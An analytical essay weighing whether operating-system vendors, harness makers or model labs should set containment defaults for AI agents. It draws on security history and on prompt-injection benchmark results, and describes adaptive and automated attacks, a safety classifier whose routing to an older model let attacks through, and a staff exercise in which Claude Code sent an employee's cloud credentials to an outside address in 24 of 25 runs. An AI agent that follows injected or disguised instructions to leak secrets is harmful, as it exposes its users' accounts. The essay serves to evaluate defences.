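The first figure comes from *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020). It has no separate comparison group, so it includes the effect of everything else that changed over five years. For example, Microsoft was also forcing people to change stolen passwords.

Google's figure is harder to interpret. Kim wrote of a 50% decrease "among those users", which suggests a comparison with the same people before enrolment. 9to5Google (2022) quotes Google as comparing them with people who weren't enrolled. ZDNet's *Google has auto enrolled 150 million users in 2-step verification* describes the measure as accounts hijacked through password theft, which would leave out other kinds of hijacking. A 50% fall across 150 million people would be a large benefit under any of these readings, but each would support a different conclusion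 about the cause.

Microsoft's comparisons between organisations are better, though Microsoft didn't choose the organisations at random. Weinert says the 2022 rollout began with customers who weren't actively using older sign-in methods, which can't ask for a second factor. Microsoft had already linked disabling those methods to a 67% lower risk of compromise, so the first customers to receive the default were safer than average in at least one respect. But many were small organisations without IT staff, which Weinert says often suffer the most compromises. These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which was stronger.

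Displacement can also distort this comparison. Suppose two equal groups of organisations each suffer 100 compromises a year. A default prevents 80 in the first group, and the attackers use the time they save to compromise 40 more accounts in the second. The protected group now has 20 compromises and the other has 140, so the protected group appears 86% safer. But the total has fallen only from 200 to 160, or 20%. Microsoft's 80% may therefore accurately describe how much its customers gained from the default but overstate how much the default reduced compromises across all organisations.

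Microsoft and Google produced all these figures themselves, and each had an interest in showing that a policy it had imposed on customers had worked. Neither company's announcement gives the number of compromised accounts behind its percentage. These figures are still stronger evidence than the macro or firewall figures, because they measure successful attacks on a known group of users. Most organisations kept the default, which came with roughly 80% fewer compromises, so it very probably prevented a good deal of harm.

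### What comparable evidence for agents would be

Equivalent evidence for AI agents would compare the number of harmful incidents among similar users with and without a containment default. Anthropic's published figures on Claude Code cover the number of permission prompts and auto mode's accuracy on past actions, but not how many users lost files or had passwords stolen.

Laboratory attack rates, such as those model labs publish for prompt injection, measure the share of prepared attacks that succeed. They are useful for comparing two models or sandboxes under the same conditions, but they do not measure how often attackers target real users or what they gain. An agent that fails against 1% of attacks can cause more harm than one that fails against 10% if people give the first access to their bank accounts and use it a hundred times as often.

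Vulnerability counts depend heavily on how hard people look for them. In the first half of 2005, Turner and colleagues counted 25 confirmed vulnerabilities in Mozilla's browsers and 13 in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but those counts don't measure how many attacks each browser's users suffered. The long list of flaws found in OpenClaw warrants the same caution, because a popular open-source agent attracts many researchers.

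Reported incidents are a more direct measure of harm, but an incident is reported only if somebody notices the damage, connects it to an agent and tells someone. A stolen password may cause harm months later, with no visible link to the web page that carried the malicious instructions. A sandbox with good logs could increase the number of reported incidents, because its users would discover problems that other users miss.

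### A staged rollout that would measure the effect

A harness maker could get much better evidence by turning its sandbox on for existing users in a random order. Those still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and everyone would eventually get the sandbox. Large companies commonly release updates in stages, so randomizing the order need not delay protection overall.

The study should include only users who have never changed the relevant setting, because they are the ones affected by a default. Both groups should have the same software and sandbox. The sandbox would start on for one group, with a switch to turn it off, and off for the other, with an invitation to turn it on. Any difference between the groups would then come from the initial setting, not the quality of the sandbox. Everyone in an organisation should be in the same group, since colleagues share projects and settings.

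Before the change, both groups could run the sandbox for some weeks in a permissive mode like the one Android used for SELinux. Microsoft did the same for 90 days when it introduced a later set of sign-in rules. The records would show which tools need repair and whether the two groups were alike at the start. They wouldn't measure harm, because many of the actions the sandbox would have blocked would be harmless.

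The harness maker should decide what counts as harm before the study begins. Harm could include files lost outside the project folder, unauthorised changes to live systems, and stolen passwords or keys. The harness maker must detect harm the same way in both groups, so it can't rely on the sandbox's own logs. Volunteers could keep a few fake passwords on their computers that trigger an alert if used. Regular surveys and backups could reveal lost files. Researchers who judge whether an incident was the agent's fault shouldn't know which group the user was in.

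The analysis should keep every user in the group they started in, including people who switch the sandbox off. If the harness maker dropped those people, it would compare only the cautious users in one group with everyone in the other. The harness maker should also record unfinished tasks, requests to run commands outside the sandbox, and users who move to another product, since a default that drives people to a less safe agent can do harm that the harness maker never sees.

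Displacement, where attackers switch to other methods or targets, is the hardest part to measure. Researchers should count all successful attacks on users, whatever the method, and keep counting for at least a year, because attackers were still changing what they used in place of macros in 2023. They should also check whether attacks on users still waiting for the sandbox rise as more people get it. They should start the baseline before any public announcement, since attackers seem to have started abandoning macros before Microsoft's block reached most people.

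Such a study would need so many users that only a company with a widely used product could run it. Suppose one user in 1,000 suffers a serious incident over three months, and the default halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 47,000 users in each group, and more to account for similarities between colleagues. If the risk were one in 10,000, the study would need about 470,000 users in each group.

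The same design could directly test whether a harness maker or an operating-system vendor sets better defaults. One group would receive the harness maker's rules and another the vendor's standard rules, with the same sandbox enforcing both.

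## When the company that sets the protection also competes

A trial like this could show whose rules prevent more harm, but not whether those rules also hold back the winner's competitors. An operating-system vendor that sells its own agents has a reason to write rules that do both. The competition objection to letting such a company decide has four steps:

1. A compulsory protection gives its owner control over what other companies' products can access.
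2. The owner sells products that need the same access.
3. The owner can therefore favour its own products.
4. So the owner should not set the rule alone.

The conclusion needs more support than this. A company that can favour its own products may not do so, and a somewhat biased rule may still do more good than harm. The conclusion also depends on someone else being able to set or check the rule without making it much worse.

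Favouritism can be obvious, as in Windows 7, where Microsoft's own components could skip UAC's prompts and other companies' programs could not. It can be harder to spot when a vendor gives its own developers early access to new interfaces, or writes a rule that applies to everyone but burdens its rivals more.

### Kernel Patch Protection

The kernel handles every request to open a file or start a program, so it is a good place to catch malware. Some antivirus products used to catch it there by patching the kernel, which means replacing parts of its code or data with their own. When a program tried to start, the antivirus code ran first and could stop it. Rootkits, malicious programs that hide themselves from the user and security software, used the same technique.

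Kernel Patch Protection, often called PatchGuard, stopped this on 64-bit Windows. Field, who worked on kernel security at Microsoft, explains in *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* that it checks whether anything has modified the kernel's code or key data, and shuts the computer down if so. It first appeared in 64-bit editions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, but Field expected it to matter most for Vista. Microsoft did not add it to 32-bit Windows. Channel Insider's *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* attributes this to consideration for companies such as McAfee, whose products had come to rely on patching.

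Microsoft refused to exempt trusted security companies. According to Field, Windows had no reliable way to tell their software from malware, and an attacker could bundle an approved product with a malicious one. He recommended supported interfaces instead, which let security products inspect network traffic, file activity and changes to Windows settings.

Symantec and McAfee, the best-known antivirus companies of the time, objected publicly in 2006, when Microsoft was about to release Vista and had begun selling its own security product, Windows Live OneCare. Channel Insider's *Back in the Doghouse* reports McAfee's argument that PatchGuard and the Windows Security Center, which displays security alerts, would make it harder for other companies' products to work with Vista. Symantec implied that Microsoft's products could bypass PatchGuard, and demanded equal access. Field's post denies that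 they could bypass it, saying that Microsoft's security products had access only to the interfaces available to everyone else.

A better argument against PatchGuard applies even if Microsoft doesn't cheat. eWeek's *What PatchGuard Really Breaks* describes a security vendor's worry about a new threat that only kernel patching could stop. Customers would be exposed until Microsoft built a suitable interface, which could take months. Microsoft's own product would face the same delay, but Microsoft would decide when it ended.

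### What Microsoft offered its rivals

Microsoft dealt with the alerts first, by releasing interfaces that let other security products show their own instead, according to Geeks to Go's *Microsoft opens Vista code to security firms*. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, thought this would satisfy both a 2004 EU competition ruling and the newer concerns. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, told reporters it was up to the security companies to say whether they were happy. Neither McAfee nor Symantec had taken legal action.

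The kernel interfaces took longer. In Computerwoche's *Security firms wait for Microsoft's PatchGuard response*, McAfee's chief scientist complains that McAfee had received no information about them, although Vista was due within months. Microsoft published a draft of the interfaces in December 2006. In *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published*, Cherry (2007) says that Microsoft agreed to provide these interfaces for monitoring specific kernel activity after a public debate involving software companies and competition authorities.

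Microsoft kept PatchGuard in place. In Computerwoche's *Microsoft releases first draft of PatchGuard APIs*, Fathi, who later published the UAC figures, insists that kernel access should be through documented, supported interfaces. The final version of the APIs was due in Vista's first service pack, which Symantec expected to be at least a year away, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Competitors bicker over Vista’s security features*. The service pack came out in February 2008, about a year after Vista went on sale to the public.

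This dispute supports the claim that a compulsory protection gives its owner control, because Microsoft's rivals had to wait for Microsoft to supply what they needed. The evidence of favouritism is much weaker, because nobody in these accounts shows that OneCare bypassed PatchGuard, and both Symantec and McAfee had their own products to protect. Channel Insider accuses McAfee of giving the impression that PatchGuard affected every version of Vista.

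Microsoft (2009) later made a broader promise in a public undertaking addressing the Commission's competition concerns. It would document any Windows interface that its own security products used and make it available to other companies' security products. If open publication would create a security risk, Microsoft could instead license the interface to security vendors on fair, royalty-free terms. Microsoft did not admit wrongdoing in the undertaking. In October 2009, Microsoft (2009) said it had made this commitment in response to feedback from security software companies. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Beefs Up Interoperability Agreements* (2009) reports that the Commission planned to monitor how the undertaking affected the market.

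### Whether competition law caused the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers around the world crashed after the security company CrowdStrike released an improperly tested update, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). The update affected 8.5 million computers. In *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*, Armangau (2024) describes grounded flights, businesses unable to take card payments and hospitals cancelling operations.

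CrowdStrike's product included a driver, a component that runs inside the kernel, so an error in it could bring down the whole computer. PatchGuard could not prevent this, because it stops software from rewriting the kernel but does not stop drivers from running there. Some of the alternatives Field had recommended in 2006, including the one for monitoring files, also relied on drivers.

Microsoft partly blamed the EU for a global IT outage. According to Brussels Signal's *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage* (2024), a spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft "cannot legally wall off its operating system in the same way Apple does", and that it had agreed in 2009 to give makers of security software the same access to Windows that Microsoft itself had.

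That is a fair summary of the promise, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft had to let CrowdStrike into the kernel. The 2009 undertaking calls for equal access without saying how deep the access must go. Microsoft had three broad choices:

| Whose security products run in the kernel | Compatible with the 2009 promise? | Could a faulty security driver crash Windows? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's and its rivals' | Yes | Yes |
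| Only Microsoft's | No, if Microsoft withholds the interfaces its own products use | Yes, if the fault is Microsoft's |
| Nobody's | Yes, if everyone gets the same outside interfaces | No |

The promise ruled out only the middle option, but that may still have mattered, because shutting rivals out of the kernel would have been easier for Microsoft than rebuilding its own antivirus product, Defender, to work outside it. If Microsoft had been free to shut rivals out, it might have removed CrowdStrike's driver years before the outage. But Defender comes with Windows, so a similar fault in it could have affected far more computers.

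A Commission spokesperson told Armangau that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and adapt its security within competition law, and that it had never raised security concerns with the Commission, before or after the outage. That September, the Commission repeated its position that competition law had not aggravated the outage (Crofts and Hirst, 2024, *Antitrust law is no impediment to Microsoft's IT security, EU Commission says*). The Commission was defending its own record, but the text of the undertaking supports its position. At most, the commitments removed one way of preventing the outage, and that way would have left Microsoft's customers relying on Microsoft not to make the same mistake.

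### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft has since begun to build the option in the table's last row. It met security companies in September 2024 and started work on the Windows endpoint security platform, a set of interfaces that let a security product monitor and block activity without running its own code in the kernel. A fault in the product should then be much less likely to crash Windows.

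Cimpanu writes in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026) that Microsoft involved the major security companies in designing its platform for running security products outside the kernel, to avoid accusations of favouring Defender. David Weston, the Microsoft executive responsible for operating-system security, acknowledges in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that "we compete with the vendors", but argues that Microsoft benefits when they succeed. At that time, using the platform was optional, and vendors could still run their products in the kernel.

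Only some competitors could take part. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) reports that Microsoft planned the private preview for members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for antimalware companies. Microsoft decides who joins, turns some applicants down and requires members to have a product already on sale. Established rivals could therefore influence the design before a new company with no product could see it.

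The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of system resources. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists when security companies plan to adopt it:

| Company | Planned availability |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender, Sophos | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | First quarter of 2027 |
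| Microsoft (Defender) | First quarter of 2027, in preview |
| ESET | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne, Trellix, TrendAI | First half of 2027 |

The move is only partial. Cimpanu expects the new products to rely far less on kernel drivers but not to abandon them, and a CrowdStrike executive quoted by Microsoft says the platform will "augment" the company's kernel-level protection. A product on the new platform may therefore still be able to crash Windows.

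Nothing in the timetable suggests that Microsoft has favoured Defender, since two rivals plan to adopt the platform before it. Treating rivals fairly would be harder if Microsoft ever made the platform compulsory, because it would then have to hold Defender to the same limits even if Defender worked better with its own driver.

### Google's checks on Android developers

Android has long let people install apps from outside Google's store, Google Play (sideloading). In August 2025, Google (2025) announced that every app on a certified Android device would eventually have to come from a developer who had registered and verified their identity with Google. Certified devices, which come with Google's services, make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to an estimate by F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android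 Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

Google argues that criminals use anonymity to keep releasing harmful apps. Its main figure, reported in daily.dev's *Android developer verification*, is that malware is 90 times more prevalent among sideloaded sources than on Google Play. That is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it doesn't measure what identity checks achieve, because Google Play differs from other sources in many ways, including Google's review of its apps.

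Suppose that one in every 100,000 installations from Google Play is malicious, compared with 90 in every 100,000 from elsewhere. Identity checks might stop a third of those 90, leaving 60, or nearly all of them, leaving only a few. We can't tell from the 90-fold figure which result is more likely. The effect is also hard to predict because criminals might use stolen identities or pay other people to register for them.

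The campaign Keep Android Open objects to a rule that requires developers to pay Google a fee, accept its terms, show government identification, provide evidence of their private signing key and list their apps. Previously, a developer could share an app with friends without dealing with Google. The campaign quotes F-Droid calling the rule an "existential threat".

Not all app stores oppose the rule. Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion all run stores that compete with Google Play, and all joined the first stage. But they also make phones that depend on Google's services, so their participation isn't strong evidence that the rule is fair.

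The rule is also easier to follow for developers who already use Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) says that most of them were already verified and that over 99% of their apps had been registered. A developer who sells only elsewhere has to open a new account and register each app. Whether or not Google intended it, a rule that looks neutral can give developers a small reason to prefer the rule-maker's store.

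### Google's concessions and the first two months

Google made several changes before and during the rollout. Students and hobbyists can use a limited account without paying a fee or showing government identification. Google first limited these accounts to sharing apps with 20 devices, then raised the limit to 50 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). A volunteer whose app becomes modestly popular will still reach that limit quickly. Google also supplied tools for registering many apps at once and a guide for open-source app collections.

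The most important concession is an override called the advanced flow. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, describes the steps. The user turns on an option in the phone's developer settings, confirms their identity, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. People who use Android's developer tools to install apps from a computer don't have to wait.

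Google says the delay disrupts scams in which a criminal pressures someone into installing a malicious app. This design is sensible because a caller who claims the victim's bank account is under attack will find it harder to keep up the pressure for a day. The design also contradicts Keep Android Open's claim that users cannot opt out. But as with Gatekeeper, the extra steps will also put off people who only want a harmless app.

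Enforcement began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play. Google had said in 2025 that the rule would cover any app on a certified device in those countries from the start. Pogorelec reports that worldwide enforcement will begin in January 2027 with the same seven stores and extend to all sources over several months.

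By November, developers had registered millions of apps, which Google says account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide. This measures adoption but doesn't show how much harm has been avoided. Even a careful comparison of the four countries with their neighbours would show little yet, because the first stage leaves out the sideloaded sources behind Google's 90-fold figure. A comparison will be much more informative after the extension to those sources in 2027, especially if Google reports malware installations from all sources.

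Public opinion is not a reliable guide to the rule's effect either. In a poll of Android Authority readers earlier in 2026, 82% called the advanced flow overkill or said it made Android less open. These Android enthusiasts are much more likely than most people to sideload apps, and they answered before anyone had experienced the rule.

### Microsoft and rival agents

Microsoft now offers containment for AI agents on Windows through Microsoft Execution Containers. It also sells Agent 365, which manages agents, and its own Copilot agents, so it competes in the market it sets rules for.

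The claim that Microsoft controls its rivals' access is weaker so far, because agents don't have to run in its containers by default. OpenAI's Codex already supports them, and Millward lists Anthropic's Claude Code among the agents expected to follow. Microsoft's control would grow if Windows blocked agents outside the containers or displayed alarming warnings about them. Employers could have a similar effect by requiring the containers for all their staff.

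There are few documented complaints about the containers. TIC's en la Web's *Los contenedores de Microsoft para agentes de IA suenan bien* (2026), an unsigned opinion piece, argues that their close integration with Agent 365, Defender and Intune encourages customers to buy more Microsoft products. This concern about lock-in is reasonable, but the article gives no example of Microsoft refusing a rival something it allowed Copilot.

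What Microsoft learns from Windows may give it another advantage. If Windows 11 sends Microsoft details of which agents people use, as Li's findings suggest, Microsoft could track a competitor's popularity without asking anyone. Those findings don't show that Microsoft has used the data this way. Microsoft could easily promise to keep security data away from the Copilot sales team, but outsiders would find it hard to check that it had kept the promise.

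Researchers could test for favouritism by giving Copilot and several rival agents the same jobs, on identical computers with the default rules, and recording every file, program and network connection that Windows blocked. Copilot might succeed more often because its developers wrote better requests, so the researchers should also submit the same request in each agent's name. If Windows allowed the request only for Copilot, Microsoft would need to explain why.

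### Model labs and rival harnesses

Model labs have a similar conflict. Anthropic sells Claude Code, while other companies build competing coding agents that use Claude models. A lab could give its own harness new models sooner, charge rivals more, or restrict their access.

At least one lab has restricted access to its models for commercial reasons. In June 2025, the coding-tool company Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude models with only a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The case shows that a lab can use its power over companies that build on its models, but it isn't an example of a lab abusing a containment default, because Anthropic didn't present the cutoff as a security measure.

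A security rule could have the same effect with a better justification. Suppose a lab allowed its newest model to run only in harnesses with an approved sandbox. The rule might prevent serious harm, but it might also keep a small rival off the market for six months while the lab reviewed the rival's sandbox. To tell whether the rule was fair, outsiders would need to know what the test required, how long each applicant waited and whether the lab's own harness had passed the same test.

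### Remedies and what they cost

The competition objection is a stronger argument for limiting a vendor's discretion than for removing it altogether. Four remedies could limit that discretion, and each has a drawback.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access for rivals | Special permissions for the vendor's own products | The vendor may have to rebuild its products, or may give everyone too much access |
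| Published interfaces | Rivals having to guess what the system allows | Documentation takes work and may help attackers |
| Independent policy-setting | A vendor writing rules around its own business | Slower decisions, and possible domination by large companies |
| An override held by the device's owner | A vendor having the final say over what people run | Criminals can trick owners into using it |

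Equal access is the easiest of these to enforce, because investigators can compare the vendor's products with everyone else's. But equal access alone doesn't make anyone safer. In 2024, Microsoft and CrowdStrike could both run code in the Windows kernel, and with access that deep, one faulty CrowdStrike update was enough to ground flights. An equal-access rule for agents should also limit the access every agent gets by default, including the vendor's own.

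Published interfaces help competitors only if they are available in time. Symantec and McAfee had to wait about a year after Vista's launch for the final PatchGuard interfaces. A vendor could reduce this problem by publishing a new interface, say, 90 days before its own products use it. Its customers would then wait longer for new features, and sometimes for better protection. The 2009 undertaking's exception for interfaces that are dangerous to publish is sensible, but someone other than the vendor should be able to check whether the danger is real.

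Under independent policy-setting, a separate body would choose the rules that the company enforces. That body could include users, researchers and companies of different sizes. It might decide, for example, that a coding agent may write only inside its project folder until the user says otherwise. Windows and the harness would then enforce that decision.

Such a body would probably be slow. Microsoft took 26 months to get from its first meeting with security companies to a generally available platform, even though it controlled the work. Agent makers change their products much faster. As one compromise, a vendor could tighten a rule immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after a fixed period unless the independent body approved it. The body would also need money and technical staff, and if the companies it regulated supplied both, it might not stay independent for long.

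An override lets owners bypass the protection when the other remedies fail, but making it hard to use affects honest developers as well as criminals. Suppose 1,000 people want an unregistered app from an honest developer, while criminals persuade 100 others to install malware. If a 24-hour wait makes 60% of the first group and 90% of the second give up, it prevents 90 malicious installations and the honest developer loses 600 users. These rates are invented, but Google could estimate the real ones by following up with a sample of people who start the advanced flow and don't finish it.

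The 24-hour delay would work less well for agents. A human scammer has to keep a frightened victim convinced until the next day, but a compromised agent can try again when the delay ends. The identity check is the part of Google's design that would transfer best, provided that the agent can't complete it on the owner's behalf.

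## The argument for model labs

The case for letting model labs set the default limits on agents starts from the fact that everything an agent does on a user's computer begins as text from the lab's model, even though the lab doesn't control the computer. The lab has trained and tested the model, so it knows better than anyone how the model goes wrong. Its training and safeguards come with the model, whichever harness a developer connects to it. When somebody finds a fault, the lab can correct it once on its own servers, without waiting for every harness maker to release an update.

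These claims about labs are all at least partly true, but they mostly concern what a model tends to do, whereas a containment default limits what an agent can do. The difference would hardly matter if models almost never misbehaved, so the case for labs depends heavily on how often their safeguards fail. Some labs now publish figures on this.

### The tools a lab has

A lab can train a model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages and emails. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained as an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its other models, so that the company could fix them before wider release.

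A lab can also write a system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before the user's request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document that accompanied the model, reports that safety instructions in the chat app's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. But when a model runs in another company's harness, that company normally writes the system prompt.

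Classifiers check the text going into or coming out of a model. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes to look for hidden instructions in tool call results. Other classifiers check for dangerous subjects such as hacking, and can send a request to an older model instead of the newest one.

The model may also refuse a request. In Anthropic's tests with Claude Code, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests, such as requests for malware, and helped with 98.4% of legitimate or borderline security work.

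Finally, a lab can attach conditions to access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's conditions for Mythos concern the customer's purpose, but a lab could also impose containment by selling a model only to customers who run it in a sandbox.

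### What a 0.1% failure rate means

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures, the success rate was around 5–6%.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. But attempts need not be independent, since some tasks may be much easier to attack than others. Suppose 93 out of 100 tasks are immune and attacks on each of the other seven succeed 1.4% of the time. The average success rate is still about 0.1%, but 100 attempts on each task would break only about five tasks, because most attempts go to the immune tasks. An attacker who improves with practice, however, will succeed more often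 than the simple calculation predicts.

The Opus 4.7 figures don't show which effect is stronger, because rounding alone could explain the gap. A true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts. Two other sets of results are clearer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an older model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks.

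| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026 test) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 tasks) |

In these tests, failures clustered in 13 tasks, where about 1.7% of attempts succeeded on average. This is good for most users but bad for anyone whose work resembles those tasks.

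Failures probably cluster across users too, because the users all have copies of the same model. The Fable 5.1 system card points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If the attack success rate is 0.1%, we would expect about one victim. But an email that deceives one copy of the model will often deceive others, so the attack is more likely to have either no victims or many.

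### Newer models and stronger attackers

Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark it used for Opus 4.7 because its models scored at or near the maximum. The replacement benchmark draws on public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. In that competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed to resist at least one (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

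The September 2026 results on the new benchmark were:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's result is impressive, but it comes from only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs, so its true single-attempt rate on this benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%.

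The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of model. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added nine tasks and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun counting cases in which a classifier passes the request to an older model.

A stronger attacker makes a much bigger difference. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker that practises on 40 coding tasks against earlier Claude models, then attacks newer models on the same tasks. In September, Anthropic published results for this attacker and for a new version with longer, more varied training. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of tasks on which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

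| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

Fable 5.1 failed against 0.1% of attacks in one test and 57% in another. Anthropic describes the second test as highly permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. That is reasonable, but it applies less to default settings, because anyone can install a popular coding agent, leave the settings alone and practise attacking it in private for as long as they like.

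Even a ranking of models can depend on who tests them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's own results for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order was reversed on the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

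These results support the claim that labs know their models well, since few outsiders could run tests at this scale. But a lab can share what it knows without setting the limits, and some labs share little. A VentureBeat comparison from June 2026 found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent work and OpenAI for one, while Google published none. A harness maker choosing limits for an agent built on Google's models would have had little information from Google to use.

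Newer models continue to get better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports progress in the cheaper Haiku 5.5. But The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

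### Whether safeguards work in every harness

Training carries over from one harness to another. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw agent and trick it into revealing a secret. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, so this was a lab's model in somebody else's harness. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. If the attempts were typical of what attackers try, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%.

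Irarrázaval had helped by adding rules to the prompt that told the agent never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. The test also covered only one channel. The same model did much worse when it used a computer's graphical interface, viewing the screen and clicking. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical one. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. The gap has narrowed, but on Gray Swan's newer benchmark Fable 5.1 still failed more often in graphical work (4.1% after 15 attempts) than in coding (0.3%). The harness maker decides whether an agent works in a coding environment, a graphical one or both.

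Safeguards outside the model don't automatically carry over to another company's harness. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without added safeguards and never with auto mode, the approval system Anthropic builds into its own products. Another company's harness benefits from the model's training but may have to supply its own equivalent of auto mode.

### Central repairs and central mistakes

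The labs' best argument is probably that they can repair faults centrally. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic ran the same models with old and improved safeguards, and the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 10.7% to 2.0%. A lab that runs such safeguards on its own servers can improve them for every customer at once. Windows memory protections, by contrast, in many cases reached users only after each developer rebuilt its program.

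A lab can also make mistakes in the safeguards it sets centrally. Fable 5.1's poor results against the automated attackers came almost entirely from one of Anthropic's other safeguards, a classifier that flagged coding requests that might involve dangerous hacking and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifier sent about 64% of requests to the older model, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack.

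A safeguard against one danger had therefore weakened protection against another. The older model was probably an easier target partly because the attacker had practised on earlier Claude models. So the perfect record on those 2,826 requests doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would resist an attacker who had practised on it.

Anthropic found this problem through its own testing and says it is working on a solution. That counts in favour of labs, since a harness maker might never have noticed it. But if labs set the limits for every harness, a similar mistake missed in testing would affect them all at once, like CrowdStrike's faulty update.

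### When the user gives the harmful instruction

All these tests depend on the attacker and the user being different people, and on the model being able to learn to trust one and not the other. In February 2026, Anthropic tested a different kind of attack in a controlled exercise on its own staff. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, as a colleague might. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

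The trick worked reliably, but all 25 runs used the same well-written prompt, so the result doesn't mean that 96% of such tricks would work.

Most model-level safeguards compare an action with what the user seems to want. If someone asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts uploading passwords, the mismatch is a warning sign. In the exercise, the user had asked for the upload, so there was no mismatch, and a safeguard that judged the user's intentions better would still have wrongly allowed it. Anthropic's engineers add that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

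The lab could block certain actions no matter who requests them. A rule against sending credentials to outside addresses would have stopped this attack. It would also stop a developer from copying a key to a new server, unless the rule included a list of the developer's own servers. The developer or the employer would have to write that list, because the lab can't.

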